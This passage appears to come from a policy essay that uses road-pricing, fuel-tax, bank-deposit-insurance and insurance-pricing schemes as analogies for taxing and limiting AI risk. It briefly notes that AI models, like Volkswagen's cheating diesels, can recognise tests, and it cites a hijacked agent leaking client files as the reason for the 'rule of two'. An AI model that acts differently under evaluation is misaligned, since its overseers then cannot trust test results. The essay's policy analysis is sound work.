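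The National Party's *Next steps on replacing petrol tax with electronic road user charges* (2025) announced that the government wants to abolish the petrol tax and move the whole light fleet of 3.5 million vehicles to road user charges. Local Matters' *Road User Charges reviewed* (2026) reported that consultation on the necessary regulations closed in June 2026. The Ministry of Transport's *Transitioning All Vehicles to RUC FAQs* (2025) says Cabinet will consider a date for the switch in 2027.

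Iceland has already switched from taxing fuel to charging by the kilometre. It began charging electric cars and plug-in hybrids this way in 2024 and extended the charge to all fuels on 1 January 2026, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Iceland moves to nationwide fuel-neutral per-kilometre charging for all road vehicles*. Vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes pay 6.95 krónur per kilometre, about a quarter more than New Zealand's light rate. Transporting New Zealand's *Iceland the first cab off the rank with universal RUC* puts the rate for trucks over 31 tonnes at about six and a half times the light rate. Iceland abolished its fuel tax on the day it extended the charge, and pump prices fell by about 30%.

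The United Kingdom plans to charge electric cars 3 pence a mile and plug-in hybrids 1.5 pence from April 2028. The government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) forecasts that the charge will affect 5.6 million vehicles and raise £1.1 billion in its first year, or roughly £200 per vehicle. Drivers will report their odometer reading, estimate the coming year's mileage and later settle any difference between estimated and actual mileage. As of July 2026, the government had not yet introduced the main legislation.

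### Charging by device or camera

Oregon ran pilots in 2006–07 and 2012–13, then opened a voluntary programme called OReGO. According to the Oregon Legislature, drivers paid 1.5 cents a mile instead of petrol tax and could record their mileage with an in-car device or phone app, or pay a flat fee. Lawmakers initially capped the programme at 5,000 vehicles. By August 2025 it had 849, in a state with more than 117,000 electric cars and plug-in hybrids, according to OPB's *Gov. Tina Kotek’s transportation plan could reshape how Oregonians think* (2025).

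The low enrolment isn't surprising, because Oregon had set the rate to match the petrol tax on a 20-mpg car. The owner of a 40-mpg car would have paid twice as much per mile by joining. A voluntary AI meter would have the same problem, because companies would join mainly if it lowered their bills. Oregon is now making its charge compulsory, starting with existing electric vehicles in July 2027.

Germany's lorry toll is more detailed than any of these. Since 2005, on-board units have used satellite positioning to record where a lorry drives on toll roads. The rate depends on the lorry's weight, axles and emissions, and since December 2023 it has included a charge of €200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A typical 40-tonne diesel lorry then paid roughly 35 cents a kilometre. Germany extended the toll in July 2024 to most lorries over 3.5 tonnes.

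Congestion charges bill drivers for entering an area rather than for the distance they drive. Stockholm tested one in 2006 and made it permanent in 2007. Cameras read number plates at the edge of the inner city, and the charge is highest at rush hour. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. New York followed in January 2025 with a $9 peak charge for most cars entering the busiest part of Manhattan. The transit authority counted about 11% fewer vehicles there in the first year. The Trump administration withdrew federal approval in February 2025, and the authority went to court to keep the charge.

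### How good a proxy fuel was

In *Does Britain or The United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?* (2005), Parry and Small calculated the best petrol tax for a government with no other way to charge drivers for these harms. The table splits this tax by purpose, in US cents per gallon at 2000 prices.

| Purpose | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 5 | 5 |
| Local air pollution | 16 | 17 |
| Congestion | 29 | 61 |
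| Crashes | 24 | 21 |
| Raising revenue | 26 | 23 |
| Extra taxed work when traffic jams shrink | 1 | 7 |
| **Best tax** | **101** | **134** |
| Actual tax at the time | 40 | 280 |

Only the carbon dioxide depends directly on how much fuel a car burns, and it accounts for 5 cents. Most of the other harm depends on how far people drive.

A fuel tax is a weak way to reduce congestion. Parry and Small estimated that only 40% of the long-run fall in petrol use after a tax rise comes from less driving, and the rest comes from more efficient cars. If a tax cuts petrol use by 10%, driving falls by only about 4%.

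A tax on miles avoids this. For the United States, Parry and Small estimated that the best rate was 14 cents a mile, and that this would bring nearly four times the benefit of raising the petrol tax to its best level. In Britain, where the fuel tax was already too high, the best mileage tax had a smaller advantage over the best fuel tax.

A tax on inference operations would probably lose some of its effect in the same way, as developers used fewer operations per answer, but nobody has estimated the AI equivalent of the 40%.

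### The dirty minority

Even a perfect mileage count does not distinguish clean cars from dirty ones. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best uniform petrol tax removes less than a third of the loss to society from local air pollution. Their earlier working paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (2013), explains that a minority of cars were far dirtier than the average. It used about 120 million California smog checks, which record each car's emissions and odometer reading.

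If emissions per mile follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape with a few very high values, then

share of the loss removed = e^(−σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of emissions per mile. The same result can be written as

share of the loss removed = 1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of emissions per mile divided by their average. In the smog checks, v was roughly one to three, depending on the pollutant, which would let a uniform tax remove between 50% and 10% of the loss.

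The second version also works for other distributions if everyone responds equally to price. If one AI query in a million is harmful, v is about 1,000 and the share is one in a million, as in the dilution argument, which makes AI a much harder case than California's cars.

Higher petrol prices also reduce driving most among the dirtiest cars, an advantage that AI probably lacks. A 10% price rise cut mileage by about 2.9% for the dirtiest quarter of cars and hardly changed it for the cleanest quarter. Because of this, the best tax was about 50% higher than one based on average emissions, and the health benefit of each gallon saved was about 90% larger. In AI, serious attackers are likely to be among the users who respond least to a price rise.

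Knittel and Sandler also tested some refinements:

- Setting a separate petrol tax for each county removed less than 5 percentage points more of the loss.
- Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of vehicles lowered the share of the loss that remained by 14 points.
- Varying the tax by type of vehicle, especially its age, helped most.

A car's age works as a basis for charging because it is printed on the registration document and older cars tend to pollute more. Charging AI by country would probably resemble the county taxes, since the same models are sold nearly everywhere. A useful AI equivalent of age would have to be just as easy to check and also correlate with danger.

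Studies disagree about the size of the loss. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, estimated that a petrol tax alone could achieve 62% of the ideal gain. But they matched 1,261 cars from a household survey to similar cars with known emissions, whereas Knittel and Sandler had readings from the actual vehicles. Two cars of the same model and year can pollute very differently, so matching may understate the emissions of the dirtiest ones. For the same reason, estimates of AI harm based on an average for each AI model would make a uniform charge look better than it is.

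Tarduno's *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* used California toll records to model congestion zones, which charge drivers by place, in three US cities. It found that the best peak charge would achieve only 30–40% of the ideal gain. That charge is lower than the harm each trip does because some drivers would switch to uncharged roads or times. A tax on AI use has the same problem when customers move to unmonitored models.

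The largest improvement in local air pollution came from rules rather than prices. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues) reports that exhaust emissions per mile from new US cars have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. A mileage charge would have given manufacturers no reason to fit a catalytic converter. A charge per token would likewise give AI developers no reason to add safeguards, which is a good argument for requiring safeguards directly.

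### Compliance and evasion

New Zealand's system shows what ordinary people have to do when their use is metered. In 1News' *Govt on next steps to replacing fuel tax with road user charges* (2025), Transport Minister Chris Bishop called the system largely paper-based and complained that people have to watch their odometers and buy distance in blocks of 1,000 km. The planned reforms would allow digital records, monthly bills and the use of devices already built into many cars, according to NZTA's *Replacing fuel tax with road user charges*.

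The UK has given up some accuracy to save people trouble. The government dropped a plan for mileage checks on cars under three years old in *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), its response to more than 5,000 submissions. It will also let leasing companies report estimates instead of odometer readings. These concessions are reasonable when a mistake costs a few pounds and a later reading will correct it. AI companies could keep much better records than most drivers, but a small business that rents one agent might need similar relief.

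Many respondents warned that the charge would encourage people to tamper with odometers. The government's main defence is the MOT, the annual safety test for older cars, at which garages already record mileage. A reading below the last official one could trigger an investigation.

An odometer has two advantages over a token log. It keeps a running total, so a driver who under-reports one year will usually have to account for the missing miles later. Other people, including the car's next owner, also want the reading to be right. An AI company can delete an old log or start a new server, and often nobody else has a record to check against the company's.

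Some distance is hard to meter even on the road. Road Pricing (2026) explains that a trailer in Iceland doesn't need its own meter if its owner records the distance separately, and suggests that this could be a compliance problem. The UK will charge all plug-in hybrid drivers the same half rate, because asking them to report electric and petrol miles separately would be impractical. A driver who uses only petrol will therefore pay full fuel duty as well as the mileage charge. A company whose AI agents work partly under supervision would present the same problem, since a count of hours doesn't show which ones were supervised.

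Tests can be unreliable too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. AI models can also recognise tests, sometimes without anyone designing them to.

### Privacy against accuracy

The UK ruled out charging by location to protect drivers' privacy, so British drivers will pay for miles they drive in France, and a mile on an empty country road at 3 a.m. will cost the same as one in London's rush hour. Parry and Small estimated that congestion was the largest external cost of British driving, so the government gave up a great deal of precision in matching the charge to the harm each mile causes. It plans to make sharing mileage through cars' built-in data connections optional.

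Germany accepted a more precise system for lorries, where the records mostly concern businesses at work. A government taxing AI might reasonably do the same for agents that control payment systems, and settle for a crude count of private chats. The more closely the charge tracks danger, the more the tax office or its auditors have to know. A monthly token total reveals little about a customer, but a record of every system an agent touched could reveal a company's suppliers or a patient's illness.

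A usage charge also has to fall on the person who decides how much to use. Iceland Car Rental turns the kilometre charge into a fixed daily fee, so a tourist pays the same fee however far they drive, although the company still owes tax on every kilometre. A flat monthly AI subscription would hide a per-token charge in the same way.

### From pricing harm to funding roads

Most of the new distance charges are meant to replace lost revenue. The UK government expects fuel duty receipts to fall close to zero by 2050 and says its charge is meant to help fill that gap over the long term. At 3 pence a mile, drivers of electric cars will pay half the equivalent fuel duty, although their cars also cause congestion. Parry and Small calculated that the best mileage tax for Britain was about 11 pence a mile at the exchange rate they used, without adjusting for the two decades of inflation since.

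The low rate partly protects electric car sales, but official forecasters still expect the charge and related measures to reduce them by about 120,000 by 2031, around 2% of the total. Some people may keep their petrol cars longer, which could raise carbon emissions.

Iceland's reform also made the tax a worse measure of carbon emissions, although distance is a better measure of congestion than fuel. Now that the fuel tax has gone, petrol costs less, and drivers pay the same per kilometre for an inefficient car as for an efficient one in the same weight class.

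Political decisions move the rates further from the harm that driving causes. In 2026, two governments held back increases for reasons unrelated to any fall in that harm. In August, New Zealand cancelled a fuel tax rise of 12 cents a litre planned for January and postponed the matching rise in road user charges to 2028. It will top up its transport fund instead, at a cost of NZ$1.476 billion, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand gov't cancels 2027 fuel tax hike* (2026). TechRadar's *Thinking of buying an electric car?* reported that the UK's October 2026 Budget froze a planned increase in fuel duty.

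Opponents of a package of transport taxes in Oregon gathered nearly 200,000 signatures against it, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Increase to Gas Tax, Payroll Tax, and Vehicle Registration Fees Referendum*, and voters then rejected most of the increases. According to the Oregon Department of Transportation, the compulsory mileage charge survived because it wasn't part of the vote.

Stockholm had more success by letting residents see the results before they voted. Most opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it afterwards. A trial of an AI risk tax could copy this only in part, because voters can't see prevented cyberattacks the way they can see lighter traffic.

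### Where the comparison fails

Roads are physical and mostly local. Cameras can read a car's number plate, and the car damages roads in the country it drives through. Iceland also has little cross-border traffic, as Transporting New Zealand points out. AI requests cross borders far more easily than cars do. People can also download a model's weights and, unlike a lorry, copy them many times, with each copy in effect starting with its meter at zero.

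The UK can meter mileage cheaply because it already registers every car and tests most of them each year. A government would have to build similar records for AI before it could rely on metering AI use.

Road harm happens often enough to measure. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, or about 40,000 a year. Parry and Small could therefore estimate the external cost of crashes at 3 cents a mile, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.5 cents. Although that range is wide, a government can set a sensible tax within it.

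The data would be almost no help in setting a charge for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose agents complete a billion runs without a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the right charge could be anything from zero to $3,000 a run. Another billion safe runs would only lower the top of that range to $1,500, and the rate might have changed by then because people were using newer models.

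A car journey also has a limited worst case. A terrible crash might kill dozens of people, and insurers can pay for most of the damage. A government can set a mileage charge slightly too low for years without putting the country at risk, then correct it. With AI, the correction could come after an irreversible disaster, when it would be too late.

Road authorities ban tankers carrying certain explosive or flammable cargoes from some tunnels rather than relying on price, because one journey could do exceptional damage.

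## Multiplying scale by a risk rating

Germany's lorry toll multiplies distance by a rate that depends on the vehicle. Insurers have long set premiums in much the same way:

charge = exposure × rate

Exposure is the amount of risky activity, and the rate depends on how dangerous that activity is when a particular customer does it. Suppose a car insurer measures exposure in miles, and two drivers each cover 10,000 miles a year. The insurer expects claims of 4 cents a mile from the driver with a clean record and 12 cents a mile from the one who has caused several crashes. Multiplying each rate by 10,000 miles gives premiums of $400 and $1,200, before the insurer adds its own costs.

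Many insurers instead charge by the car-year, which is one car insured for one year. A driver who covers 2,000 miles then pays as much as one who covers 20,000, unless the insurer adjusts the rate for mileage. A good risk rating can therefore partly correct for a poorly chosen base.

The permission-weighted charge on agent hours has the same form.

### What American banks pay

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a US bank fails, and it charges banks for this protection. FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*, a rule that took effect in April 2011, describes the charge as a rate multiplied by a base. Until then the base was domestic deposits. The rate depended mainly on a bank's capital and on ratings from FDIC examiners, who scored things like management and liquidity from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Before adjustments, the rate ranged from 0.12% a year for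 the safest banks to 0.45% for the riskiest, or $1.2m to $4.5m on $1 billion of deposits.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act changed the base to total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything a bank owes. The FDIC calculated that an average rate of 0.0847% on the old base, or 0.0529% on the new one, would have kept its fund above zero from 1950 to 2010. The table applies those rates to two invented banks.

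| | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic deposits | $0.85bn | $50bn |
| Assets minus tangible equity | $0.9bn | $90bn |
| Charge on the old base | $0.72m | $42.4m |
| Charge on the new base | $0.48m | $47.6m |

The new base shifts part of the cost to banks that borrow in ways other than taking domestic deposits. The FDIC had added a surcharge for banks that relied heavily on secured borrowing, which it dropped when the base changed. An AI tax that began with tokens sold and later included tokens used in-house would similarly shift part of the cost to developers that use their own models heavily.

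The FDIC also wanted its ratings of large banks to change when a bank takes on a risk, before any loss occurs. An AI rating should likewise rise when a business gives an agent a new password, not after the agent has misused it.

### How insurers price AI

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposed this premium formula for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

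Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of one per unit of exposure. The system factor includes whether an agent recommends payments or makes them. Accumulation is the risk that one fault in a popular model affects many customers at once.

Suppose an agent makes 2 million calls a year, and one call in a million causes a $50,000 loss. The expected annual loss is $100,000. Multiplying this by 0.75 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.2 for accumulation gives $135,000. If the profit margin is 10% of the premium, the premium is $150,000.

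Trout and colleagues call the usual exposure measures, revenue and company size, crude. They would rather use API calls or tokens, with data from model providers, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from vehicles. They also want discounts for safeguards, and point out that nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents.)

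Few insurers price AI risk this way yet. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, technology companies can buy ordinary professional cover with an AI clause added, priced by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. Some specialists assess the AI itself. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before insuring it. Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits. Munich Re sells a warranty that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. None is described as charging by the token.

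Insurers have little claims history to work from. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin audit trails and don't always behave the same way twice. Snape (2026) reports in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* that the insurance broker Lockton expects autonomous transactions to change pricing.

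A tax office could use insurers' ratings but shouldn't copy their premiums, which reflect expected payouts rather than harm to outsiders. If an agent deletes its owner's database, an insurer may have to pay even though no outsider is harmed. The insurer pays nothing for the harm to outsiders when an agent helps to cause a power cut and nobody can prove it.

### Permits weighted by risk

A permit scheme fixes a total amount of activity and lets the price vary. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed one in a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need tradable permits for each run. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier:

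permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

A run of 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the smaller run would cost more, which can't happen under a flat charge on training compute.

A developer needs permits before the training run, when there is no finished model to test. The regulator would therefore have to rate the developer's security and its previous model, then correct the bill later. The multiplier could also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much computing. That makes sense if better safeguards have halved the danger, but lenient evaluators could raise the cap even if the danger hadn't fallen.

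*AI Cap-and-Trade* would limit inference and leave training alone, because its authors fear that a limit on training would damage research. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and do not set out to prevent catastrophes. Each company would receive free allowances:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise a particular company. A regulator could use this factor as a safety rating.

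But the allowances grow with use, which is a serious flaw in a risk tax. A company that doubles its operations eventually gets twice the allowances, so it has a reason to save electricity per operation but much less reason to run fewer agents. The paper's proof that companies would perform fewer operations treats each company's allowance as fixed.

### Bills for the three systems

In the three-system example, a government could put a fixed charge on building the research model to cover the $450m of harm that doesn't depend on use. It could also charge for tokens in all three systems, at rates that depend on permissions and safeguards. With a basic rate of 20 cents per million tokens, the right ratings are 1 for the chatbot, 20 for the agent service and 5 for the research model.

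A real regulator would not get these values exactly right. Suppose it uses only two ratings, 1 and 10, rates both the agent service and the research model 10, and sets the fixed charge at half the correct amount.

| System | Expected harm | Uniform charge of $1.54 | Accurate ratings and fixed charge | Crude ratings and fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $100m | $769m | $100m | $100m |
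| Agent service | $400m | $154m | $400m | $200m |
| Research model | $500m | $77m | $50m + $450m | $100m + $225m |

The crude version collects only $625m, but every bill is closer to the harm than under the uniform charge. If token use again falls by 5% of its original level for each dollar of tax per million tokens, the yearly loss to society from mispriced tokens is about $42m with no tax, $38m with the uniform charge and $11m with the crude ratings. (These losses are smaller than the earlier ones because most of the research model's harm no longer counts as harm from tokens.)

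The fixed charge affects whether the developer builds the model. If the charge were $450m, the developer would build only a model worth more than that to it. If the charge were $225m, it would also build one worth $300m, and everyone else would bear $450m of expected harm. For an open-weight model, much of the fixed charge should instead apply when the weights are released.

### Why several imperfect taxes can help

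Governments can't cheaply measure each car's emissions on the road. Fullerton and West (2002), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, worked out how other measures could replace a tax on those emissions. A fuel tax encourages people to drive less, a tax on engine size encourages them to buy smaller engines, and a subsidy encourages them to fit pollution-control equipment. If all drivers were identical, these three measures at uniform rates would work as well as an ideal emissions tax.

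Flat rates fall short because drivers differ. A fuel tax that varies by vehicle and a vehicle tax that varies with mileage both still work, because each multiplies exposure by a rating. If each gram of pollution does half a cent of damage, the fuel tax should be 30 cents a gallon for a car that emits 2 grams a mile and gets 30 miles per gallon, and 75 cents a gallon for one that emits 10 grams a mile and gets 15 miles per gallon.

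Fullerton and West found in 2010 that a fuel tax alone achieved 62% of the ideal gain, and that adding the best uniform taxes on engine size and vehicle age raised this to 71%. But when they set all three rates as if everyone drove an average car, the gain was only 61.5% of the ideal. Adding taxes therefore helps only if the government sets the rates well.

Taxes on engine size and fuel also overlap, so the ideal tax on a larger engine includes a rebate for the extra fuel tax its owner already pays. An AI tax that combined a flat charge per token with a separate charge on permissions would need a similar correction, since agents with wide permissions may also use more tokens.

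### Gaming the rating

In their 2010 study, Fullerton and West ruled out a fuel tax that varies by vehicle, partly because drivers might siphon fuel from a clean car into a dirty one. Similarly, a business could buy tokens taxed at the chatbot rate and use them to run an unsupervised agent. The risk rating would have to depend on how the tokens are used, so somebody would have to inspect the business that runs the agent.

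Lowering the agent service's rating from 20 to 10 would save it $200m a year, enough to pay for excellent safeguards but also for a lot of lobbying and test preparation. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that applicants for cyber insurance used to say they had multi-factor login when, half the time, they hadn't set it up properly. It also says that an evaluator that sells the insurance isn't independent. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the limits of AI taxes, and a rating that officials can adjust for each company is clearly vulnerable to it.

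A regulator could choose the evaluators itself, pay them from a common fund and retest systems at random. If it caught one false rating in ten, the penalty for a company that had saved $200m through a false rating would have to exceed $2bn to make cheating unprofitable. When insurance premiums don't reflect risk, safe customers tend to decline cover and dangerous ones tend to buy it. A tax avoids this problem because it is compulsory.

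Detailed ratings also favour companies with large compliance departments. The FDIC uses its detailed scorecard only for large banks, generally those with at least $10 billion of assets. A tax office could give small businesses a standard rate for each type of agent and let them apply for a lower one. It should not exempt them just because they are small, since a small company can sell a very dangerous tool.

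### Losses nobody can pay for

Suppose a developer with $50bn of assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1bn a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $50bn, so it would expect to pay only $50m a year in damages.

Insurance can't close this gap. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover catastrophes costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. They suggest layered coverage like that for US nuclear power, where insurers cover about the first $500m, the industry together covers roughly the next $13bn, and the government covers the rest. A tax has an advantage here because a government can collect $1bn a year from a company that could never pay $1 trillion.

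It would first have to know that the chance is one in 1,000. The FDIC could check its rates against 60 years of data that included two banking crises, but AI has no comparable record. Trout and colleagues argue that even ordinary loss data will soon be out of date, because the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. They would use realistic trials to estimate how often a system fails, and simulated attacks to estimate how badly it fails.

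Those tests may be good enough for wrong refunds and deleted bookings, though the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership, says current evaluations aren't fit for underwriting. The tests can't show how often someone will use a model to start a pandemic. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

### Limits for the worst risks

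A tax allows any company that pays it to run its agent, however bad the worst outcome could be. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The objection is at least as strong for acts that could cause an irreversible disaster.

Governments can set fixed limits on the worst risks and charge for the rest. US banks already face both, since they must meet minimum capital rules however much they pay the FDIC.

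Trout and colleagues describe a limit of this kind for agents, called the "rule of two". An agent may do at most two of these three things:

- process input from untrusted sources
- read private data
- communicate with outsiders or make important changes inside the company

Removing any one of the three stops a hijacked agent from sending a client's files to a thief. An inspector can check the rule without estimating the harm a leak would do. The charge can then vary among the agents that comply.

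Limits also make the remaining rates easier to set. Suppose a type of agent does $2 of ordinary harm per million tokens, and estimates of its catastrophic risk range from 10 cents to $100 per million tokens. If banning one permission removes the catastrophic risk, the government only needs to estimate the ordinary harm. The ban also gives up the permission's benefits, so it is easiest to justify for permissions that most businesses don't need, such as letting an agent copy its own weights to another server.
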